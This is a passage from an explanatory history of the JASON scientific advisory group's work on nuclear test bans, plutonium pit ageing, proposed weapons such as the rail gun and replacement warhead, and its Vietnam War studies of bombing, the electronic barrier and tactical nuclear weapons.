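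Hydronuclear tests may be more valuable to a country that is still learning to build bombs. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had pressed this subject on the Jasons in *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994), a memorandum to the participants in their summer study that year. Its companion paper, *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?*, argued that such tests could help develop first-generation weapons of 10 to 30 kilotons. If that is right, a treaty that permitted them would help newcomers more than the United States.

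JASON took the case for 500-ton tests more seriously. A test of that size can ignite the boost gas, and supporters argued that designers could then estimate how the primary would perform with full boosting. If the laboratories rebuilt an aging primary with new parts, such a test would give them some confidence that it still worked.

Drell and colleagues agreed that such tests could add confidence, but pointed out that the same argument could justify testing indefinitely. The laboratories would have to test the actual rebuilt warheads, and they might still be rebuilding warheads decades later. Tests that stopped after a few years would improve the theory and computer models, but could not check a part made after testing ended. A treaty that permanently allowed 500-ton tests would only limit the size of explosions, which would defeat the purpose of a complete ban.

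JASON thought the government had better uses for its effort. Each primary has a performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield that designers expect from it and the lowest yield the weapon needs to work. The laboratories could widen this margin by adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often. JASON considered all the margins adequate and warned the laboratories against changes that might make warheads less reliable.

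JASON also reviewed past warhead faults that had taken nuclear tests to find or fix. Most came from incomplete or inadequate design work, and JASON was persuaded that the laboratories had corrected them. If a new fault were serious enough to undermine confidence in a warhead, a useful test would probably need a yield of more than 10 kilotons. The small tests under discussion in 1995 would therefore not have helped when the country most needed to test.

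The study concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its arsenal and could join a test ban of unlimited duration. This confidence was based on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. The conclusion depended on the government continuing to pay for stewardship and being ready to leave the treaty if an unexpected technical problem threatened a supreme national interest.

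Outsiders can follow this reasoning but cannot check all of it, because the details of the margins are in a classified report. The study also acknowledged that changes in aging parts might reduce confidence over the longer term. It did not examine in detail how to verify a ban on very small tests, but it noted that a limit at very low yields would require monitors at the test sites.

### Clinton's choice and the Senate's refusal

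JASON finished the study on August 3, 1995, and the government cleared the summary for release the next day. On August 11, Clinton announced that he would negotiate a "true zero yield" treaty, which would ban even small nuclear explosions.

Finkbeiner wrote that the study allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty. It certainly made the decision easier, because the weapons laboratories had wanted to keep the option of small tests, and a panel that included some of their own retired designers had concluded that these tests were of little value. But Clinton also had assurances from the laboratory directors that they could maintain the arsenal through stewardship, and without those the study would probably not have been enough. He promised to support the stewardship program and to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential warhead, which was much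 the same combination JASON had recommended.

The laboratories got a large research program in return for giving up tests. According to Mello, the Jasons regarded compensation for the loss of testing as the "basic principle" of the stewardship plan. The laboratories disliked JASON's answer on small tests but liked its answer on funding, so it is hard to describe the group simply as their ally or their opponent.

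Clinton signed the treaty on September 24, 1996, with the pen that John F. Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Ratification needed two-thirds. During the debate, the laboratory directors testified that the arsenal was safe and reliable but could not guarantee that stewardship would always adequately replace tests.

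The Senate's stated reasons were the reliability of the arsenal and the limits of verification, according to Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟*. JASON had addressed reliability at length, but its confidence depended on the stewardship program, which was still new in 1999. A senator could accept every finding in the study and still doubt that later governments would keep funding the program. The study offered much less to senators who worried about cheating.

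The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, countries have set off fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before.

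### The argument since October 2025

In October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and does so all the time in many ways. The order could have meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles that carry warheads. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said it did not mean underground nuclear tests, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*.

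In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He repeated the charge that Russia and China have secretly carried out such tests, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage." Both countries deny the charge, and some experts have questioned it. Russia has said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

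Decoupling is part of this dispute because the United States says that China used it to muffle a test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn more about the signals from such tests. NNSA (2026) said researchers had used radioactive tracers, seismometers, instruments for very low-frequency sound and other sensors, so they were looking for other signs of a test besides ground shaking.

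JASON's findings have had little visible part in the dispute. Neither the NNSA announcement nor Reuters' report of DiNanno's testimony mentions the group. Its 1995 study is still relevant because it examined what small tests would add. If Russia and China are testing below the level needed for boosting, JASON's reasoning suggests that similar U.S. tests would do little for the country's existing warheads.

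The other countries might gain more, since American designers had more than 1,000 tests to learn from and a country with fewer might learn more from each new one. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, consulted experts who similarly expected other countries to follow a full-scale American test with tests of their own and use the opportunity to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

The 1995 study also assumed that the United States would not develop new warhead designs. JASON has since studied proposed warheads and the aging of plutonium, but its 1995 conclusion covered only weapons that the laboratories had already tested. The case for testing a new design would depend partly on how much the design differed from those weapons.

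## How has JASON judged proposed weapons and ageing warheads?

One of JASON's sponsors told Finkbeiner that giving the group an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Jasons guessed that they had saved the government billions of dollars by finding the flaws in such technologies, but few of the cases are public. More is public about their reviews of nuclear warheads, because Congress ordered several of them and the government released summaries. In most of these reviews, JASON found the existing warheads in good condition, which was awkward for officials who wanted to build new ones.

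### Missile defense and particle beams

Missile defense took up much of JASON's first decade. Researchers in ARPA's Defender program looked for ways to shoot down incoming warheads, and one of their hardest problems was telling warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Once both reach the air, the balloon slows much more sharply than the warhead. A defender who waits to see the difference has less than a minute left to fire. The attacker can use heavier decoys that keep up with the warhead for longer, but each one takes up room that could have held another warhead.

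In 1962 Gell-Mann took up the broader question of whether missile defenses would make the country safer. Two years later, at a Pugwash conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, he and Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. They were speaking for themselves, and their argument went well beyond the technical questions JASON now keeps to.

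Some Jasons proposed weapons themselves. Christofilos, who had proposed the Bassoon submarine scheme, wanted to destroy warheads with beams of electrons traveling at nearly the speed of light. Such a beam would arrive almost at once, so the defender could wait until the air had separated the decoys from the warheads. But electrons repel one another, and a beam crossing miles of air can spread out or whip about. ARPA funded research on the idea, under the name Seesaw, from 1958 to 1972. It gave up because the weapon would have cost too much and nobody had shown how to get the beam through the air.

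### The Army's rail gun

Finkbeiner gives only one real example of a program that JASON stopped, a rail gun for the Army. A rail gun sends an enormous electric current up one metal rail, across the projectile and back down a second rail, and the resulting magnetic force launches the projectile. JASON found that the gun could shoot farther and faster than conventional artillery, but that making it small enough for a tank would take too many improbable breakthroughs. The Pentagon's research and engineering office then cancelled the program.

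A tank shell leaves the barrel with roughly 10 million joules of energy, which a 1,500-horsepower tank engine takes about nine seconds to produce. But a projectile that leaves a six-meter barrel at 2.5 kilometers a second is inside it for only about five thousandths of a second. To deliver the energy in that time, the gun needs about 2 billion watts, as much as two large nuclear reactors generate. The tank would therefore have to carry equipment that could store the energy and release it all at once.

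JASON objected to the size of the equipment, which is much less of a problem on ships. The Navy continued developing a rail gun until 2021.

### How plutonium ages

The Energy Department's questions about warheads are harder to settle without nuclear tests. Many concern the pit, the grapefruit-sized plutonium shell in a warhead's primary. The Rocky Flats Plant near Denver made up to 1,200 pits a year until it shut down in 1989, after federal agents investigated environmental violations there. Los Alamos has made only a few dozen since, so nearly all the pits in the arsenal are now 37 to 48 years old.

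A pit's main ingredient, plutonium-239, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. Only about 0.3 percent of it decays in a century, so a pit will not run short of plutonium, but the decay raises concern about damage to the metal. Each decaying nucleus emits a helium nucleus and recoils, and together they knock thousands of nearby atoms out of place. Most of those atoms settle back, a process called annealing, but the helium stays and collects in tiny bubbles.

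*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of a JASON study completed in 2006, examined how ageing could spoil a pit. The change in the metal's composition matters little. About 0.5 percent of it is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, a poorer nuclear fuel. If this change were the only effect of ageing, pits would last from several hundred to over a thousand years.

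A change in the crystal structure could do more harm. Manufacturers add gallium to keep the plutonium's atoms loosely packed. Without it, the metal would tend to collapse into a form that takes up nearly 20 percent less space. Hemley and colleagues reported that this happens slowly in old samples and does little damage to the metal as a whole. They also considered whether radiation might open small holes in pits and make them swell, as happens to some metals in reactors. Nobody had seen this in the plutonium used for pits, and theory suggested it would not happen.

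They were less sure how ageing affects plutonium's strength. Old plutonium is stronger than new in slow tests at ordinary pressure, but a warhead's explosives crush the pit extremely fast and at enormous pressure. It was unclear whether the slow test results were useful for predicting strength under those conditions.

Since no pit was a century old, the laboratories made some plutonium age faster by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as quickly as plutonium-239. A sample then accumulated decades of damage in a few years. Because this left less time for the damage to anneal, the laboratories kept the samples at different temperatures to try to reproduce normal annealing. Measurements of density and strength showed similar changes in the artificially and naturally aged plutonium.

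### The 2006 estimate

Senator Muskie could not get JASON's help for Congress in 1971, but by the 2000s Congress was ordering NNSA to hire the group. According to Finkbeiner, Congress has occasionally refused to renew a program's funding until JASON has reviewed the program. When NNSA sent Congress the result of a review of pit lifetimes in November 2006, it said the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2005 had required the review.

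Los Alamos and Livermore did the experiments and estimated the lifetimes. JASON's job was to decide whether their science was good enough. The laboratories compared each primary's performance margin, or spare yield, *M*, with the total uncertainty, *U*. The government can certify a warhead only while *M* is larger than *U*. In the simplest case, aging reduces the margin by a known amount *S* each year and leaves the uncertainty alone. The lifetime *T* is then

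*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*

where *M*₀ and *U*₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warhead starts with a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, and loses 0.01 of margin a year. It lasts 200 years. A warhead that starts with a margin of 1.2 lasts only 20. If the designers have underestimated the uncertainty by 0.1, each loses ten years, which hardly matters for the first warhead but halves the life of the second. If they are also unsure how fast the margin shrinks, *U* grows every year and both lifetimes are shorter.

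Hemley and colleagues made the same point about warheads with thin margins. They thought the important work for these was to understand the weapon as it was when new. They wanted the laboratories to have several of the estimates checked within weeks, and the laboratories had mostly done so by the time the public version appeared.

JASON judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid and found no reason for near-term concern about aging plutonium. It concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. NNSA had previously estimated 45 to 60 years. The laboratories' own minimum for most pits was 85 years, a figure that people often credit to JASON.

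Some laboratory leaders never accepted this. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018) quoted Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, who disagreed "significantly" and pointed out that plutonium also reacts with other parts of the weapon. JASON's lifetimes covered only the aging of the plutonium, so his objection is partly to how people used them. Wallace also worried that an enemy could use a burst of neutrons to destroy an old pit that would have survived when new. Los Alamos makes pits, so its director had a stake in whether the country needed more.

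Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert who directed Los Alamos until 1997, made a more serious criticism. He said the two laboratories had been under pressure to agree on something JASON could review, and had left important questions open. Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted old underground experiments in a way he thought might require new lifetime estimates. If he was right, this would undermine one of the main grounds for JASON's 2006 conclusion, the lack of harmful aging in the test data. Hecker also blamed the review for a steep decline in research on aging.

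### A new warhead without a test

NNSA also worried that repairs might degrade the warheads even if the plutonium lasted. Its life extension programs replace worn parts with new ones that are as similar as possible, and the agency feared that small differences would add up until nobody could vouch for a weapon without testing it. It proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design with wider margins, safer materials and better protection against unauthorized use. A Defense Science Board task force agreed that life extension was "clearly not a sustainable approach", according to *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, a history by the Congressional Research Service.

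The House Appropriations Committee told NNSA to have JASON evaluate the design, particularly whether the country could build and deploy a new warhead without an underground test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* noted that the design's primary came from SKUA-9, an explosive device that designers had tested thoroughly but never put into a weapon.

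JASON said in an unclassified summary dated August 29, 2007, that "certification is not yet assured", the Arms Control Association reported. It found that the plan for certifying the warhead needed more work. JASON wanted better measures of how closely the design resembled weapons the country had tested, more experiments without nuclear explosions, and computer models that could predict when a warhead would fail as well as how it would perform. It also wanted to know how the new materials would age. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reported that JASON also had doubts about a new technology for making a stolen bomb useless.

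A month later, in a press release headlined *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007), NNSA said JASON had concluded that the warhead could be certified without a test, given "additional technical, experimental and peer review enhancements". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, criticized that condition in *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), remarking that with enough enhancements the Hindenburg would have been fine too. He suspected that NNSA's plan might have produced a warhead that the country could not certify without testing. NNSA's account was not simply false, since JASON had not said that the warhead was impossible, but it left out the sentence that most directly answered the committee's question.

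Congress gave NNSA none of the $88.8 million the agency requested for the warhead in fiscal year 2008. It refused again the next year, and the Obama administration canceled the program in its 2010 budget. Finkbeiner wrote that JASON's study helped to doom the program. That seems fair, though the study was only one factor. The House had already voted in July 2007, before JASON finished, to give the program no money. Critics could also cite the 2006 pit study, which made replacing the old warheads look much less urgent.

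### Keeping the old ones

After the replacement warhead program ended, NNSA asked JASON to compare the remaining ways of maintaining the arsenal. The laboratories could refurbish a warhead with nearly identical parts, reuse pits and other nuclear components from retired weapons, or replace some or all of the parts with modern designs. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that aging and past repairs had made existing warheads harder to certify. It concluded that the methods already in use could extend their lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". These findings contradicted both the Defense Science Board's task force and NNSA's argument that small changes add up.

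Opponents of new warheads were delighted by JASON's study. Lewis (2009) wrote in *JASON LEP Study* that warhead replacement was dead, or should be. Kristensen and Oelrich, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, called JASON's study an "unambiguous rejection" of claims that the country needed replacement warheads for reliability.

They had good grounds for saying so about reliability. But JASON had not rejected replacement for every purpose. Putting certain safety and security features inside the nuclear part of missile warheads would require reused or replaced components, and JASON recommended studying the costs and benefits. It also said the difficulty of certifying a warhead depended on the details of its design, not on whether the laboratories called the work refurbishment or replacement.

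JASON's finding that the old warheads could last for decades depended on continued maintenance. JASON warned that the program that inspects stored warheads for faults was becoming inadequate, and that unstable funding and worsening working conditions were putting the laboratories' expertise at risk.

A few years later, the government proposed a more complicated plan called "3+2". Land-based and submarine missiles would share three nuclear explosive packages, and aircraft would carry two other types of warhead. JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) answered questions from NNSA, some of them from Congress.

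Sharing designs may save less than it appears to, because each package would have to fit two different vehicles. The three shared packages would become six missile warheads, each needing its own tests. A package designed for both vehicles might also have a smaller margin than one designed for either. JASON knew of no compelling analysis of whether sharing would help or hurt overall, and asked for one as soon as possible. It saw a benefit in having different types of warhead, since an undiscovered flaw in one might not affect the others, but the advantage of a third type was small where few warheads were deployed. The administration had already postponed the first shared warhead by about five years, so JASON did not cause that delay. The 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention such a warhead.

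### The 2019 letter

Senate appropriators returned to the subject of plutonium in 2018, telling NNSA to have JASON estimate the minimum and likely lifetimes of the pits in current warheads and assess whether old pits could be used in modified weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018).

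JASON produced a letter of about two and a half pages, with a classified appendix. NNSA (2020) explained to Congress that the requested study was too large for one summer, so the agency, JASON and Senate staff had agreed to start with a brief update and decide later whether to do the full study. In the letter, dated November 23, 2019, JASON wrote that current assessments "do not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". But it also warned that the computer models might not be valid for old pits, and that the laboratories had not given research on aging enough priority since 2006. JASON had come to agree with much of Hecker's complaint on this.

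The letter then urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". JASON reasoned that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that some pits would reach 80 years old even if all went well. That age is still within the 2006 lifetime estimate of 100 years for most warheads, so the recommendation was a precaution.

The wording of NNSA's question may have influenced JASON's advice. NNSA asked whether anything "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability" would help against aging. New pits were already part of the premise, so JASON did not have to weigh them against other measures, such as changing the boost gas to widen a warhead's margin. JASON could still have left manufacturing out of its advice, but it chose to recommend it.

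Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the letter gave no data to support this recommendation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*. Steve Fetter, of the University of Maryland, noticed that JASON wanted research into when aging would become a problem, which implied that nobody yet knew. Mello (2020) recalled that Los Alamos itself had told congressional staff in 2012 that aging did not require replacing the pits in deployed weapons. NNSA accepted all of JASON's findings and said it was on track to make at least 80 pits a year during 2030.

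### The argument over new pits

Congress ordered a fuller study in its appropriations for fiscal year 2024. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated March 25, is the unclassified summary of that study. NNSA first released it on July 15 with the findings blacked out, citing the exemption for internal government deliberations. On August 7 it re-released the summary with the findings visible, but it has kept the full report secret, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

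The laboratories began to see some effects of aging after 2010. JASON described the changes as gradual and said they "do not call into question present weapons performance". It was much less emphatic about manufacturing than in 2019, saying the country should establish the ability to make pits because it "may be needed" if aging causes problems later. JASON also asked NNSA to speed up Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of plutonium as explosives crush it, without setting off a nuclear explosion. It warned against basing major decisions on statistical studies of old data collected for other purposes. The summary does not give a pit lifetime in years. NNSA's laboratories are supposed to have updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

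NNSA still plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River in South Carolina, and Congress requires it to be able to make 80. The South Carolina plant is provisionally estimated to cost $25 billion, and NNSA expects to finish it between late 2031 and mid-2035. NNSA employees told government auditors they doubted the schedule. If both timetables hold, the new assessments will be ready before the plant is. Officials have also talked of making 100 pits at Los Alamos by 2028.

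Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that JASON's findings do not support a requirement for 80 pits a year. The summary gives no such number, but even long-lived pits eventually need replacing. In 2018 Donald Cook, a former head of NNSA's weapons programs, calculated that replacing every pit in the stockpile of 3,882 weapons once a century would take about 40 pits a year. Because nearly all the pits were already about 30 years old or more, catching up would raise the figure to 65 or 70. Keeping every pit below about 85 years old would take 80 a year.

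Mello replied that NNSA could wait until 2050 and then make 160 pits a year with two shifts, replacing the whole stockpile in about 25 years. If the oldest pits went first, the last would be about 86 years old when replaced. Cook objected that some pits need up to 72 hours of heat treatment, which ties up the equipment regardless of staffing, so doubling production could mean doubling the plant. The two men could accept the same pit lifetime and still disagree about when to build, because that also depends on how quickly a factory can work and how many warheads the country keeps.

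Aging may not be the main reason for the new pits. Los Alamos completed its first pit suitable for the arsenal in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. It was made for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say*, Spaulding argued that new pits were mainly for new weapons and that NNSA should first try reusing some of the thousands it has in storage.

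JASON's 2015 study only partly supports him. It found early work on reusing old pits encouraging, but too preliminary to show that they would work with the less sensitive explosives the military prefers. Those explosives are much less likely to go off in an accident but deliver less energy, so a pit designed for the older kind is harder to crush properly. The W87 was the only missile warhead the country had certified with such explosives, and there were few spare W87 pits.

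## What did JASON do in the Vietnam War?

JASON began studying the Vietnam War in the summer of 1966. The United States was defending the government of South Vietnam against communist guerrillas, called the Viet Cong, and the North Vietnamese army. North Vietnam sent men and supplies through a few mountain passes into Laos and south along a network of roads and footpaths that Americans called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In March 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had begun Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam intended to cut these supply lines and frighten its leaders into negotiating.

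JASON studied whether the bombing was working, whether a barrier could close the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons. Much of what outsiders know about how these studies began comes from Seymour Deitchman, an IDA analyst who had just spent two years setting up the Pentagon's research program for the war. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalled that the Jasons were troubled by the seemingly endless bombing and hoped to help the country find a way out. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, helped them ask Secretary of Defense McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara said he would. Deitchman, who had helped design the barrier, was writing nearly forty years later and warned readers not to trust his memory completely.

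### Was the bombing working?

North Vietnam was a poor target for bombers. It was mostly agricultural and got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, so it had few factories worth destroying. Its roads were cheap to repair. Nearly 100,000 people worked full-time repairing bomb damage and four or five times as many worked part-time, according to Palladium, and they kept pace with the bombing. At the Mu Gia pass, one of the main routes into Laos, the road ran along a ledge cut into a steep hillside. American pilots bombed the area constantly but could rarely hit the road, and traffic hardly stopped.

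JASON concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South and had not broken the country's will. One JASON report, quoted in Palladium, found that the bombs had "strengthened popular support of the regime".

Deitchman wrote a short paper on the ground war for the same study. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. But the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong started most of the fighting, so if too many of their men were dying, they could attack less often until new recruits replaced them. Deitchman concluded that the United States could not win a war of attrition on those terms.

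The study's weak point was its data. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who helped McNamara plan the war, complained that the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman remembered that McNaughton saw this as a failure of the study because the Jasons had not proved that the strategy was working. McNaughton was right that the numbers were poor, but he was relying on the same numbers to run the war, so their uncertainty should have worried him about the war as well as the report.

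McNamara was more receptive. In October 1966 he advised Johnson to stop increasing the bombing and to build a barrier. Palladium reports, without citing documents, that he copied lines from a JASON report into a memo to the president, told journalists off the record that Rolling Thunder was failing, and drew on JASON's analysis again in his farewell speech. JASON probably strengthened doubts McNamara already had, since Deitchman remembered him saying at the briefing on the summer's work that all the spending on bombing did not seem to be producing results.

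Johnson did not take the advice on bombing, though the government built a barrier. McNamara resigned in November 1967, after again failing to stop the bombing, and the campaign continued for another year. According to Palladium, the United States dropped 864,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam, compared with 500,000 tons in the whole Pacific theater of the Second World War.

### The electronic barrier

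The Jasons wanted to give McNamara an alternative to bombing the North. They spent the summer in Santa Barbara, California, studying how earlier barriers had worked and how the trail was laid out. They read reports from American reconnaissance teams, transcripts of prisoner interrogations and French colonial documents going back to the 1890s. Deitchman thought they were the first to work out the trail system as a whole.

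The Jasons decided that a physical barrier would be pointless. Garwin, who had recently joined JASON, listed more than 30 ways the North Vietnamese could defeat one. Instead, they designed an electronic barrier. Aircraft would scatter small mines, called Gravel, to keep people off parts of the trail, and drop noisemakers that would go off when someone disturbed them. Sensors in the trees would pick up the noise and send a radio signal to an aircraft circling overhead, which would relay it to a central computer. Operators would work out where the noise came from and call in an air strike if they judged that enemy forces had caused it.

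The Jasons thought the system might be ready about a year after the government decided to go ahead. Most of the components existed, though they needed further development. Running it would cost about $800 million a year, not counting aircraft or the factories to make the mines and sensors.

The electronic barrier was also vulnerable to countermeasures. People who could reopen a bombed road overnight could probably clear mines, set off noisemakers on purpose or cut a new path around the sensors. In their report, the Jasons considered how the North Vietnamese might respond.

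When the Jasons briefed McNamara around the start of September, he stopped them and said he had already read the report. He opened it to pages he had marked and asked questions, mostly about the barrier. A few days later he met some of the designers at the Cape Cod house of the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, where they discussed countermeasures at length. Deitchman recalled that they gave the barrier about a one-in-twenty chance of success. McNamara decided to build it anyway, although military opinion ranged from skeptical to hostile and the Jasons thought it needed more study.

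Deitchman did not explain where the one-in-twenty figure came from or what would have counted as success. If he remembered it correctly, McNamara's advisers had not oversold their idea. McNamara seems to have cared less about the odds than about having an alternative to the bombing, and Deitchman thought he liked the barrier partly because it was something new to try.

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a longtime Jason, denied that the barrier was JASON's work. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he said that a separate, more senior group in Massachusetts had designed it. This group called itself JASON East and used JASON's administration for convenience. Dyson had some basis for this, since Kistiakowsky and Zacharias were eminent Massachusetts scientists from outside JASON, and an early planning meeting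 took place at a girls' school in the state.

But Deitchman said he had worked out the basic scheme at that school with five Jasons, including Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall. The detailed design followed in California, where Dyson said the real JASON was. As Deitchman remembered it, the scientists who briefed McNamara included JASON's chairman, Harold Lewis, and its first chairman, Goldberger. JASON clearly had help from outsiders, but several of its leading members designed and presented the barrier.

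### The barrier in use

The barrier worked poorly on the trail. The sensors were unreliable, and the Air Force disliked having a computer operator tell it what to bomb. The barrier may have made the journey slower and more dangerous, but North Vietnam continued to move supplies through Laos, and in the spring of 1972 it was able to attack the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

The sensors were much more useful at Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the border with Laos. In January 1968, about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded some 5,000 Marines there. The military placed sensors around the base, and the Marines used the signals to predict where the enemy would assemble and to aim artillery and air strikes. According to Deitchman, the officer in charge of the artillery had visited the Jasons in Santa Barbara and already understood the system. The base held. A Marine officer told Congress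 that American casualties would have been twice as high without the sensors, though nobody can check that estimate.

Khe Sanh was an easier problem than the trail because the Marines knew roughly where the North Vietnamese had to be and had guns close enough to fire before they moved. On the trail, the North Vietnamese could choose among many routes and might be gone before a strike aircraft arrived.

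The barrier also failed to reduce the pressure to bomb North Vietnam, which had been its designers' main hope. The government built it and continued the bombing, so the Jasons had helped to add a new kind of air war in Laos to the one they wanted to end.

### Why the nuclear study began

Dyson said the nuclear study began with a remark at a party in the spring of 1966. In *What is JASON?* (2003), he recalled a high-ranking officer with access to Johnson saying that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. In the 1998 interview, he identified the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dyson could not tell whether Taylor was joking.

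Deitchman had often heard other military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass for good. He thought McNamara might have asked JASON to study the idea, but Dyson and his co-author Steven Weinberg, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, both said they had decided to do it themselves. The other two authors were Gomer, the chemist who had preferred to work on arms control, and the physicist Courtenay Wright.

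In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only attacks on military targets in the war zone. They left out moral judgments and gave politics only a few pages. The four men spent a combined three months on the study and called nearly all their conclusions tentative. The Pentagon kept the report secret until 2002, then released it with some technical details removed.

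### What could nuclear weapons hit?

Dyson and colleagues found that nuclear weapons could quickly destroy the ten airfields still in use in North Vietnam, along with bridges and missile sites. They thought accurate conventional missiles might soon be nearly as good against bridges.

Soldiers were much harder to hit because they moved in small groups under the trees. In one American exercise, a plane flew eight missions over about 350 military targets, including tanks and artillery, and its crew and cameras found none. A slower plane found 31 percent of 72 targets. Larger bombs would not have solved this problem, since pilots first had to know where to drop them.

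War games at the RAND Corporation had made nuclear weapons look far more effective than games at the Research Analysis Corporation did. In one RAND game, 310,000 communist troops marched through the mountain passes within days, and 208 nuclear weapons killed 140,000 of them in a month, or more than 600 per weapon. The Research Analysis Corporation's games produced an average of about 100 casualties per strike. Dyson and colleagues thought RAND's figures were probably ten times too high because its players had not let the enemy adapt. The real North Vietnamese army sent its men south in small groups over many months.

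The other games had also ended too early, because a detailed game took so long to play that it could cover only a few days of war. Dyson and colleagues asked what would happen if the players continued for two or five years. They expected the enemy to retreat into the forest after heavy early losses and fight on as the Viet Cong already did, leaving a smaller American force in a stalemate.

### Could they close the trail?

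A few hundred large weapons could have blocked every pass and trail between North Vietnam and Laos by knocking down the forest. But Dyson and colleagues wrote that "a tree can only be blown down once". After the North Vietnamese cut a path through the fallen trunks, more bombs would achieve little, and the trunks would shelter people from the blast.

Dyson and colleagues guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, a compromise between one foot, which they felt was too little, and 100 feet, which they felt was too much. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear about 2,800 miles in a month, so the group expected the North Vietnamese to reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two. Even if the work took several times as long, the trail would not stay closed for years.

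The United States could also have used nuclear weapons to attack roads, trucks and bridges continually, as it was already doing with ordinary bombs. A RAND study had estimated that one nuclear weapon was as effective as about 12 ordinary bombing missions. Rolling Thunder had involved almost 29,000 missions in its first year, so matching it would have taken about 2,400 nuclear weapons. Because that year included a 37-day pause, Dyson and colleagues put the requirement at 3,000 a year, which still would not have stopped porters and men pushing bicycles from getting through.

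Radioactive fallout looked like a way to keep the trail closed for longer. For fallout spread evenly over a strip of ground, the dose to someone walking across is approximately

dose = 60,000 × *Y* / (*L* × *V* × *T*¹·²)

where the dose is in rem, a unit of radiation exposure. *Y* is the explosive energy from nuclear fission in megatons (thousands of kilotons), *L* is the length of the barrier in miles, *V* is the walker's speed in miles an hour, and *T* is the fallout's age in days. The depth of the strip drops out, because spreading the same fallout over a deeper strip makes it weaker but the walk longer.

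Dyson and colleagues assumed that soldiers would accept a dose of 40 rem, which they could receive twice without noticeable effects. For the barrier to still give that dose after two weeks to a man walking at three miles an hour, it would need one megaton for every 20 miles. A 100-mile barrier would need 5 megatons every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year. Even with 1,000 bombs a year, each would have to release 130 kilotons.

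Explosions that large would send fallout high into the air, and the wind would carry it well beyond the barrier. People 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks. If the wind blew toward them half the time, they would receive about 400 rem in a year, ten times the dose of a soldier who crossed once. Dyson and colleagues concluded that any barrier strong enough to stop soldiers would threaten the lives of everyone within 200 miles.

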